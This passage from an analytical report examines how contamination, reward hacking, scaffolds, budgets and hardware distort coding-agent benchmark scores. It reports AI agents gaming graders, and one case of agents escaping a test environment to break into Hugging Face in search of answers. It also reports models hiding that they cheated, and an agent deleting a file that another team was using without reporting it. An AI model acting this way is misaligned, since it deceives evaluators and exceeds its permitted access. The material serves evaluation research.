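| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

Gemini's larger drop is not comparable with the others, because the researchers tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure. Renaming accounted for most of the loss in the other models. Rewording the issues made almost no difference, which suggests that these models did not rely on the exact text.

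Disguising the code might also lower scores by replacing names that tell a reader what the code does. An engineer, too, would have more trouble with a database class called `LedgerSuite`. To check this, Chen and colleagues also disguised the 110 new tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini passed 17.3% of them with and without the disguise. If the disguise doesn't make unfamiliar tasks harder, the 11.2 points this model lost on Verified are an estimate of how much familiarity had raised its score.

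That is the best available comparison, but the control is small. A pass rate of 17.3% is only about 19 tasks. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its passes on Verified when the tasks were disguised. The same proportional loss on the new tasks would have been four or five passes, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. Chen and colleagues ran the control on only one model, and none of their four models was among the strongest available.

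Familiarity in this experiment includes more than leaked fixes. In one Django task, an agent went almost directly to the right file and finished in 37 actions. With the names disguised, it took 217 actions and submitted the same patch. The agent could no longer use its knowledge of where things are in Django, which an experienced Django developer also has. A company that works on Django may want the score to include that knowledge, but the disguised score is probably the better guide for a company with a private codebase.

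GPT-5.4-mini scored 2.2 points above GPT-5.1 on the original tasks and 0.6 below it on the disguised ones. The second gap is too small to establish that the ranking reversed, but the difference in how far the two models' scores fell shows that familiarity can account for a lead of a few points.

### Looking up answers and exploiting the grader

An agent with tools can also look for the answer during the test, for example in project history that the harness should have removed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, while searching for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident appears in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. An agent can instead satisfy the automatic check without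 doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, that all five cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Evaluators therefore can't rely on an agent's own account of how it passed.

Evaluators have to look at what the agent did. A person or another model can read the log of each run, but Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both can be unreliable judges. Efroni instead builds a known shortcut into each task so that software can detect whether an agent used it. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use the planted shortcuts, although an agent might still find one that nobody planted. In *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents make software run faster, an automated screen flags suspicious runs. Reviewers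 then check those runs against hidden correctness tests, measurement logs and the code, and experts decide the borderline cases.

Cheating rates differ widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Rates can also differ widely between models from the same company. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

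A cheating rate of 62.8% in Gray Swan's scenarios does not mean that 62.8% of a model's passes on a coding benchmark are false. The scenarios are not SWE-bench tasks, and Gray Swan counts some behaviour as cheating that would not help an agent pass a hidden test. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

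The tracker does show that cheating rates vary between systems, and this variation can change a ranking. Suppose agent A honestly solves 70% of a benchmark's tasks and never cheats. Agent B honestly solves 65% and passes a fifth of the rest by cheating, so it scores 65 + 0.2 × 35 = 72% and ranks above A. Cheating would probably matter much less among the OpenAI and Anthropic models with the lowest rates, unless they cheat more on coding benchmarks than in Gray Swan's scenarios.

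An agent's tendency to cheat also varies with its circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

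Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat did little to prevent cheating, as 34% of agents still cheated afterward. The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. One model could therefore have very different cheating rates in a scaffold where it works alone and in one where agents can read each other's work, so no single correction for how much the model cheats would fit both.

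Knowing the cheating rate is not enough to correct a score. Suppose that an agent passes 70% of its runs and that 8% of all its runs are passes it got by cheating. There are at least three ways to remove them:

- Counting the dishonest passes as failures gives 62%.
- Leaving those runs out altogether gives 62 ÷ 92 = 67%.
- Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would probably give something between 62% and 70%, because the agent may solve some of them honestly.

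The rerun comes closest to measuring ability. Counting the passes as failures better suits a company that wants to know how often it would receive honest work. An agent that cheats when it can is less useful to that company, even if it could have done the task properly. Evaluators who report a corrected score should say which method they used.

### Sound and unsound routes to a pass

An agent can also reach a working patch without cheating and without doing anything an engineer would recognise as diagnosis and repair. This concerns the substantive aspect of Messick's framework. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence in the logs of eight models working in OpenHands, a common scaffold, on SWE-bench Verified tasks.

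Sahoo and colleagues' software labels each action as exploring the code, changing it, checking the result or bookkeeping. For each of 47 tasks, it merges several successful runs into a map of routes known to work. It then scores other runs by how much of the map they cover and how orderly they are. An agent that explores, edits and then tests scores higher than one that keeps retrying the same failed edit. They call a successful run with a low score a Lucky Pass.

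Of 1,136 successful runs, 122 (10.7%) were Lucky Passes. In 42 of these, the agent tried one thing after another until something worked. Another 41 were partial fixes that passed because the tests had gaps, and in 19 the agent made a quick change and never checked it. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 had the third-highest pass rate (77.3%) but only the sixth-highest score for its process.

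The overall figure is fairly reassuring, since nearly nine in ten passes came from a reasonably orderly process. It may even slightly overstate the problem, because Sahoo and colleagues classify 15 of the 122 Lucky Passes as valid solutions that took an unusual approach. Without those, the share falls to 9.4%. The cut-off for a Lucky Pass is also somewhat arbitrary, because they chose it for how well it separated successful runs from failed ones in a pilot study and did not ask engineers which runs showed sound work. Human programmers use trial and error too, and an evaluator who cares only about finished patches may not mind it.

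This method also cannot detect when an agent remembers a fix. The agent can open the right file, make the change and run the tests, and its log will look like excellent engineering. An orderly process is therefore evidence against luck and blind guessing, but not against contamination.

### Coaching for the test

Developers also train models on tasks that resemble a benchmark without using the benchmark itself. The nearest human equivalent is a test preparation course, and Messick took part in a long dispute about whether such courses undermine the SAT. In 1981 he and Ann Jungeblut reviewed the studies and found that average gains grew with the hours students spent preparing, but each additional hour added less. Raising scores by much more than 20 to 30 points would have taken nearly as much time as full-time schooling.

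The size of a gain does not reveal what the student learned. In a 1982 article, Messick separated three things that coaching might do, and they have different consequences for validity. In terms of the earlier equation, X = T + B + E, they change different parts of the score:

- Coaching can improve the ability itself, as a good mathematics course does. T rises, and the higher score is accurate.
- It can remove irrelevant difficulty, for instance by showing a nervous student how the answer sheet works. B was negative and moves towards zero, so the new score is more accurate than the old one.
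- It can teach tricks that work only on the test, such as spotting the right option from its wording. B becomes positive, and the score overstates the ability.

Training on repository issues might teach a model to trace a fault through unfamiliar code, which is real engineering. It might teach the model to call the scaffold's tools correctly and submit its patch in the required form, so that mistakes with the format no longer hide what it can do. Or the model might pick up habits that help only on this kind of test, such as following the naming conventions of a few Python projects. All three raise the pass rate, so telling them apart requires results from other tasks.

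*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) collects such results for seven publicly available models that other groups had trained on records of agents resolving issues. The training had raised their SWE-bench Verified scores by 13 to 33 points. Shibaev and colleagues tested the models on three new kinds of task from Django, the project with the most tasks in Verified: writing a method from its description, completing a half-written method, and repairing a broken one. They also tested them on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

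Of the 28 comparisons with the original models, 10 showed gains and 18 showed declines. If the training had improved coding ability in general, most should have shown gains. Skywork-SWE, one of the seven models, rose from 7.0% to 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but its success at repairing broken Django methods fell from 47.4% to 41.8%.

Two of the seven sometimes failed to follow the instructions for the new tasks, and they account for some of the largest drops. Without them, the count is 9 gains and 11 declines, which looks more like no overall change than damage. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence of a real change.

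Shibaev and colleagues conclude that the training produced specialists in one kind of task. That rules out a large general improvement in these models, but it does not show that they learned only tricks. In the new tasks, the model received a file and had to answer in one go, without a scaffold, so the tasks could not measure whether it had become better at searching a large codebase or at running tests and reacting to the results. Learning to operate the scaffold would also raise the SWE-bench score without changing the other results, and in Messick's terms that would make the score more accurate. The original model's 7.0% may have understated its ability to fix bugs, since it could already repair 47.4% of the broken methods, although those were easier to locate.

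Differences among benchmarks may also explain the limited transfer. Shayanfar and colleagues note that their patch measurements can show how two sets of tasks differ, but not why an improvement on one fails to carry over to the other.

Training on other tasks can also raise benchmark scores. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) describes agents that practised on synthetic exercises, such as finding what a piece of code depends on, and never trained on resolving issues. Its project page reports that the base model still gained 25.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, 7.9 on a benchmark for writing tests and 5.1 on one for building libraries. Because none of the exercises were SWE-bench issues, tricks specific to that benchmark are an unlikely explanation, but some of the gain may come from learning to use the tools, which all three benchmarks require.

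A developer could separate the remaining explanations by giving the untrained model thorough instructions and worked examples for the scaffold, and measuring how much of the gain appears without training. That part of the gain would come from removing the difficulty of using the scaffold. The developer could then run both versions on other agentic tasks that use the same tools but need different skills, and on bug fixes in unfamiliar projects with different tools. If the trained model keeps its advantage on the unfamiliar bugs, it has learned something about fixing bugs, but if the advantage disappears when the projects or tools change, most of the gain is specific to the test.

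## How scaffolds, budgets and machines change the score

An agent can understand a bug and still fail the task because it runs out of steps, loses track of a file it read earlier or uses more memory than its container allows. How often this happens depends on the scaffold, the budget and the computer as well as the model. But leaderboards and announcements often credit the score to the model alone.

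### What a scaffold does during a run

A language model sees a repository only through the text that the scaffold sends it. Each request starts with instructions and descriptions of the tools. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this opening text at about 16,600 tokens in Anthropic's Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. (Many researchers call the scaffold a "harness", which is easy to confuse with the evaluation harness that runs the tests.)

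The rest of the request is the history of the run so far. Claude Code and OpenCode condense the history when it gets long. Mini-SWE-agent keeps all of it, and the run ends if the history outgrows the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that SWE-agent offers the model 35 tools while Aider offers none. It also reports that Agentless takes the model through a fixed sequence of stages, while SWE-agent lets the model react to the result of each action.

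Small choices in a scaffold's design can decide whether a task succeeds. In Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.8-27B sometimes exceeded the maximum response length. Claude Code then prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did not, and 34 of its runs on one set of 447 tasks ended with a cut-off response. All but one of those runs failed. A leaderboard score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold.

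### The same model on the public leaderboard

Liu and colleagues looked at how much one model's scores vary across scaffolds on the SWE-bench leaderboard. Their data, retrieved in July 2026, consist of 254 submissions from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 134 are for SWE-bench Verified, and only 61 of those name a single identifiable model.

For models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold scores was 15.6 points. The largest gap was 29.8 points, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks depending on which of nine scaffolds it used. By comparison, the scores of the top thirty submissions span 8.8 points.

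The comparison makes scaffolds look somewhat more important than they are. The top thirty scores are close together partly because they were selected for being high, and the gap between the best and worst scaffolds tends to grow with the number compared. Liu and colleagues also found five cases where a team had submitted the same scaffold with the same model more than once. Scores within each group differed by a median of 5.4 points. In the widest case, three submissions of a scaffold called epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, probably because its developers kept changing it.

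Liu and colleagues make no causal claim. Teams choose their model and scaffold together, and some put more work into the combination than others. The 15.6 points include these differences between teams and chance variation in single runs, as well as any effect of the scaffold.

### Why a fixed correction fails

A scaffold can help one model more than another, so evaluators can't always correct for it by subtracting the same number of points from every model's score. Liu and colleagues examined nine cases where two scaffolds had each run the same two models. In six of them, the gap between the scaffolds differed significantly from one model to the other, which statisticians call an interaction. Epam-ai-run solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4. Epam-ai-run and Agentless ranked in one order with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in the opposite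 order with GPT-4o.

An invented example shows why this defeats a fixed correction:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Model B | 52 | 58 | 55 |
| Average | 56 | 54 | 55 |

Scores seem to be one point too high with scaffold 1 and one point too low with scaffold 2. Correcting for this gives model A scores of 59 and 51, and model B scores of 51 and 59. Model A still leads by 8 points with scaffold 1 and trails by 8 with scaffold 2. Any fixed correction for a scaffold changes both models' scores equally, so it can't change the gap between them.

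Neither model is better in general, but an evaluator can still say which is better for a particular group of users. If 70% of that group used scaffold 1, model A would average 57 and model B 53.8.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found an even larger interaction between model and scaffold. Devstral-2 passed 63.5% of Verified in a minimal scaffold called nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, passed 31.4% in nano-agent and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. Changing the scaffold therefore cut Devstral-2's lead from 32 points to half a point. Each figure is an average of ten runs, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

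### Controlled comparisons with current models

The leaderboard data can't separate a scaffold's effect from that of the team behind it, and most of the models in it are old. In 2026, Liu and Han ran a controlled comparison of three scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) with seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and several Chinese models. All seven models attempted the 45 tasks in Verified that reviewers had rated as taking over an hour, and four also attempted most of the rest. Liu and Han blocked internet access because, in early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the human fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

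They also reran agents with nothing changed, which most earlier comparisons had not done. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the 45 hard tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed 26%. Many of the changes cancelled out, so overall pass rates moved less.

No scaffold was consistently best. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On the larger set, Liu and Han ruled out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of twelve pairwise comparisons of scaffolds.

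The exceptions both involved OpenCode, which did worse than the other scaffolds with one model and better with another. With Qwen3.8-27B, it trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, where some of its runs failed because responses were cut off. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than 2 on the others. A company that tested OpenCode with only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

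Costs differed more than scores between scaffolds. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in pass rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) had found a similar pattern with three scaffolds, two models and 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, and most of those differences could have been due to chance, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40.

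Other evidence suggests larger effects. Gorinova and colleagues list nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, with scores from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in ForgeCode. Run-to-run variation is too small to explain that gap, but the entries come from different teams, as on the SWE-bench leaderboard.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares seven scaffolds with three models under one protocol and reports substantial differences. Hermes Agent had the highest average with all three models. Some of the variation in such a comparison may come from how well the evaluators connected each scaffold to the benchmark. Liu and Han point out that one scaffold in this benchmark scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

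Scaffolds may matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, lists scores that span 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (33.6% to 53.6%) but only 4.4 points for the later Opus 4 and 4.5 (73.2% to 77.6%). However, Starace (2026) tested this prediction in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, using three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. Contrary to Starace's prediction, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions.

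Researchers also disagree about whether scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. *ReCreate* (2026) examines five scaffolds for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. The best scaffold solved 147 tasks. Together, the five solved 184 different tasks, but only 52 were solved by all five. *ReCreate* interprets this as evidence that scaffolds direct the model towards different solvable tasks.

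But repeated runs of one scaffold can also differ this much. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports repeated runs of its scaffold with GPT-4 on the same benchmark. A single run solved 17.9% of the tasks on average, while 31.3% were solved at least once in five attempts. Five attempts with one scaffold raised the share solved by about 75%, compared with 25% for the five scaffolds in *ReCreate*. The comparison is rough because the models and starting scores differ, but it shows that the *ReCreate* result needs a control in which one scaffold is rerun.

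The best evidence on strong models in well-developed scaffolds, from Liu and Han, suggests that the choice of scaffold usually moves a Verified score by a few points. That is enough to reorder the top of a leaderboard, and a particular combination of model and scaffold can gain or lose much more.

### Separating the sources of variation

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, extends the division of scores into signal and error by giving each source of error its own term. The object of measurement is whatever the evaluator wants to compare, such as models. A facet is a condition of the test that could have been different. For a coding agent, the main facets are the scaffold, the task, the machine and the run. Each source of variation has a variance component:

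Var(result) = V(model) + V(scaffold) + V(task) + V(machine) + V(interactions) + V(run)

The interactions include V(model × scaffold), which is what makes the ranking reverse in the two-by-two example.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to nine agent benchmarks. If the object of measurement is the model and every model attempts the same tasks in the same scaffolds, their formula for the reliability of a ranking is:

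reliability = V(m) ÷ [V(m) + V(m×t)/nₜ + V(m×s)/nₛ + V(rest)/(nₜ × nₛ)]

Here m, t and s stand for model, task and scaffold, and nₜ and nₛ are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. V(rest) is the remaining variance, including variation between runs. Testing on several machines would add a term for the model-machine interaction, divided by the number of machines.

V(scaffold) is not in the error term because a scaffold that helps every model equally does not change their ranking. On a public leaderboard, entrants choose their own scaffolds, so V(scaffold) would count as error too.

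Suppose that, in squared percentage points, V(m) is 40, V(m×s) is 20, V(m×t) is 200 and V(rest) is 1,500. Three possible designs give:

500 tasks, 1 scaffold: 40 ÷ (40 + 0.4 + 20 + 3) = 0.63

1,000 tasks, 1 scaffold: 40 ÷ (40 + 0.2 + 20 + 1.5) = 0.65

500 tasks, 3 scaffolds: 40 ÷ (40 + 0.4 + 6.7 + 1) = 0.83

Doubling the number of tasks barely helps because most of the error comes from using a single scaffold. Adding two scaffolds helps much more.

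The calculation changes if the object of measurement is the complete agent. V(m), V(s) and V(m×s) now all count as signal, and the error consists of differences in how agents do on particular tasks, plus V(rest). If V(s) is 20 and V(s×t) is 150, the reliability with 500 tasks is:

80 ÷ (80 + (200 + 150 + 1,500)/500) = 0.96

The data are the same as before, but they rank agents much more reliably than models.

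Hardy and colleagues found this difference on all nine benchmarks. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability for models by at most about 0.10. For someone who wants to rank models on agent tasks in general, spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

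These figures are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The SWE-bench part covers 24 models in 26 combinations, so only two models appeared in both scaffolds. The benchmarks also mostly compare a general scaffold with one built for the benchmark, which may create larger interactions than a comparison of three mature coding products would. The results clearly show that a ranking of agents can be reliable when the ranking of the models inside them is not, but they don't establish how large that difference in reliability is for software engineering.

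### When the scaffold belongs in the score

Whether the scaffold causes construct-irrelevant variance depends on what the score is used to claim. A company buying a coding product gets the model and scaffold together, so the scaffold's contribution belongs in the score. A researcher comparing models should treat that contribution as irrelevant, and needs results from several scaffolds.

For safety evaluators who want to know whether a model could do something dangerous, the best result anyone could get matters more than the average over scaffolds. A poorly suited scaffold adds construct-irrelevant difficulty and makes the model look safer than it is.

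Training makes it harder to separate a model from its scaffold. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on records from one scaffold scored up to 29 points lower in another. Skill with a familiar scaffold is useful to customers who will use that scaffold, but it is poor evidence of how the model would perform in others.

Evaluators can't always separate the effect of the agent tool from the effect of reasoning effort. Epoch AI's *terminal bench* page, which scores combinations of model and agent tool, notes that some tools set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways an evaluator can't see or correct. More effort usually means more computation and often a better answer. Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require each submission to state the model, scaffold version and environment, and to include at least one result where something other than the model changes.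 That result would be most useful with a rerun, so that readers could tell whether the change had any effect.

### Time and token budgets

A budget can limit the actions, time, tokens or money an agent uses. Shibaev and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM-32B on writing missing methods in Django with different limits on the number of actions, or steps. It scored 39.6 with a limit of 10 steps and 63.5 with a limit of 75. It scored 66.6 when it answered in a single response without a scaffold. The 10-step result alone would greatly understate the model's ability to write methods.

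Budgets also interact with scaffolds. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model only 20,480 tokens of context and 480 seconds for each of 169 Verified tasks. With the standard scaffold, which sent the full history, the model solved 43 tasks. It solved 72 with a modified scaffold that shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The limits were unusually tight, and shortening the history would help less if the agent had ample context.

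Limits and errors can affect one model much more than another. *Reference Tables*, by the software company nilenso, gives the results of 730 SWE-bench Pro runs each for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 hit a timeout, context limit, cost limit, formatting error or similar problem in 292 runs (40%), compared with 87 (12%) for Sonnet 4.5. Some of those runs still submitted a patch. GPT-5's pass rate was 36.3% and Sonnet 4.5's was 43.7%. Higher limits might narrow that gap, although they would not help with formatting errors, and some of the runs would have failed anyway.

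As with the time limit on the SAT, whether a budget distorts the score depends on what the test is meant to measure. Working within a reasonable cost is part of an engineer's job, so a limit can be relevant if users would set a similar one. But a 10-step limit on a task that needs 30 steps mostly tests whether the agent can take shortcuts. Evaluators could report pass rates at several budgets to show whether an agent fails because it needs a larger budget or because it can't solve the task.

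### The computer that runs the test

The amount of memory available can change a score. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 2.0 results did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container problems. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the figure Terminal-Bench recommended for each task, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run.

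The engineers then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six settings, from a strictly enforced limit to no limit. From the strictest setting to the loosest, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the pass rate rose by 6 percentage points.

Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut errors to 2.1% but had no significant effect on the pass rate, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising it further cut errors by another 1.6 percentage points and increased the pass rate by almost 4. The agents were now solving tasks in ways that the lower limit had prevented, such as installing large packages or running tests that needed a lot of memory.

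On one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models began by installing a full set of data science libraries. Under strict limits, this used up the memory before they had written any code. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. A strict memory limit favours the second approach, and a generous one lets both succeed.

A crash from a brief memory spike is irrelevant difficulty under almost any definition of software engineering. Rewarding economical solutions is harder to classify, because engineers sometimes have to work on small machines. Anthropic recommends setting the shutdown limit high enough to prevent accidental crashes but low enough that the extra memory does not noticeably raise the pass rate. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the benchmark's recommended amount met both conditions.

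The effect on SWE-bench was smaller. Anthropic ran 227 of the benchmark's problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the pass rate by 1.54 points. The engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model responded more slowly when demand was high, but they did not measure the variation. They advise scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

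Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. This removes most accidental timeouts, but it also means that being slow barely lowers an agent's score. On the leaderboard run, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, a difference that pass rates do not measure.

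### What repeated runs can and can't correct

An agent's score also varies when nothing in the set-up changes. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two scaffolds, each at two settings, ten times on all 500 tasks in Verified, for 60,000 runs in total. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

One setting was temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Scores still varied at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most likely token, because of small numerical differences in how computers run the model. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

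The size of this variation determines how large a lead has to be before it means much. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two agents that each ran once has a standard deviation of:

√(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.1 points

Two equally good agents would then differ by 3 points or more about 15% of the time. Averaging ten runs of each would reduce the standard deviation to 0.7 points, so a 3-point lead would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

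An average score also doesn't show how consistently an agent solves the same task. With R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview passed 34.4% of the tasks in a typical run. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. The 52.9% figure is useful to someone who can check several patches and choose a good one, while the 15.5% figure is more relevant to someone who wants to let the agent work unsupervised.

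Partial scores and varied set-ups can produce even more noise. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran each of 432 combinations of task and settings five times, and attributes about 54% of the variance in scores to differences between runs. Giving agents more information about the task had a larger effect than changing the model.

Averaging repeated runs reduces this noise but, as in the earlier reliability example, does not reduce errors that recur in every run. If an unsuitable scaffold lowers an agent's score by 5 points and its scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the typical error is √(5² + 1.5²) = 5.2 points after one run and √(5² + 1.5²/10) = 5.0 points after ten.

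Agents can also make the same mistake every time they attempt a task. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, had four models attempt 50 Verified tasks five times each in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 runs, but only 44.4% passed. On 19 of the tasks, all five patches failed. The five patches for each of these tasks resembled each other far more than patches for unrelated tasks did, which suggests that GPT-5 kept misreading the issue in the same way. Asking it to explain the bug before editing any code raised the pass rate only to 46.0%.

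GPT-5 was consistently wrong on those 19 tasks, so its consistency there is not a sign of competence. The score may still be accurate. If GPT-5 misunderstands these issues, five failures correctly reflect something it can't do.

Every model failed the same eight of Mehta's 50 tasks in every run. Mehta calls these tasks "interpretation traps", where the obvious reading of the issue leads away from the real fix. But Mehta uses the hidden tests as the standard of correctness, and some of the eight tasks may have tests that reject reasonable solutions, as Aggarwal and Hu found in 23% of Verified. More runs could not show whether the models misread the issue or the tests are wrong, but an engineer could find out by comparing the patches with the issue and the tests.

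## Whether agents have the stable latent trait that psychometric models assume

GPT-5 failed the same 19 of Mehta's 50 tasks in every run. Psychologists often explain such consistency in people with a latent trait, a stable, unobserved property that causes someone to succeed or fail across many tasks. Researchers now fit statistical models of latent traits to coding agents and report an "ability" for each one. Some of these models' assumptions suit agents badly.

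### A trait as a cause or as a summary

In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) distinguish two kinds of measurement model. In a reflective model, the trait causes the responses. Being dominant, for example, tends to make people agree with statements such as "I would make a good military leader". In a formative model, the researcher builds the variable out of the measurements. Socioeconomic status, for example, combines income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases a person's status rather than resulting from it.

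"Software engineering capability" could be a reflective or a formative construct. On the reflective view, an agent has a general skill that causes it to pass tasks. On the formative view, the phrase is a label for a sum of separate skills, such as fixing bugs and reviewing code, which may have nothing in common. Success at fixing bugs is evidence about code review if one skill lies behind both, but not if capability is only a sum.

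This question applies even to a plain pass rate. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) points out that a total score used to estimate a trait is itself a measurement model, because it assumes that every item contributes equally.

### The two-parameter model

Item response models make the reflective view precise. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a system passes a task is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

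- P is the probability of a pass.
- θ (theta) is the system's ability, meaning its position on the latent trait.
- b is the task's difficulty, the ability at which a system has a 50% chance.
- a is the task's discrimination, which controls how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability.
- exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

A system whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty has an 88% chance of passing if the task's discrimination, a, is 2, but only a 62% chance if a is 0.5. The task with the higher discrimination separates strong systems from weak ones much better. The Rasch model is a simpler version that gives every task the same discrimination.

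Researchers estimate all the abilities and task parameters together from a table of passes and failures. If the assumptions hold, they can compare two systems that attempted different tasks, which a pass rate does not allow. The formula also implies a single ranking of systems, because a system with higher θ must have a better chance on every task.

### One dimension

A single ranking fails if systems have different strengths. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed how 1,348 language models answered 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One set contains 250 yes-or-no questions. A model called BgGPT got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong, as it would if it always answered "Yes". Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their scores on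 the set were 49% and 51%, so a one-dimensional psychometric model fitted to these questions would give them similar abilities and miss the difference.

Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model's total depended on which answers happened to be correct, and removed that contribution. After this adjustment, two models whose totals differed by 14 questions ranked 717 places apart.

The corrected ranking is not necessarily better. In a separate experiment with 17 models, Luo and colleagues compared a similar correction with a direct change to the test, in which they scored the text of each answer instead of its letter. The correction lowered the correlation between the two rankings from 0.98 to 0.88. Subtracting an estimated nuisance from a score is therefore not a substitute for removing it experimentally.

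A coding agent's total score can hide uneven strengths. One agent might be good at Django tasks but bad at searching unfamiliar code, while another with the same pass rate has the opposite strengths. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends item factor analysis, which looks for groups of tasks that systems tend to pass or fail together, to check whether a benchmark measures one thing. The analysis requires results for each task, which many developers do not publish.

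### Independence of tasks given the trait

If a single trait explains the results, passing one task should be unrelated to passing another among systems of equal ability. Psychometricians call this local independence. It fails when tasks share something besides the trait, as they do in SWE-bench Verified, where nearly half the tasks come from Django. An agent that knows how Django's database code is organised has an advantage on many of those tasks.

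Even a weak link between tasks makes a benchmark less informative than its size suggests. If n outcomes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is:

(σ² ÷ n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

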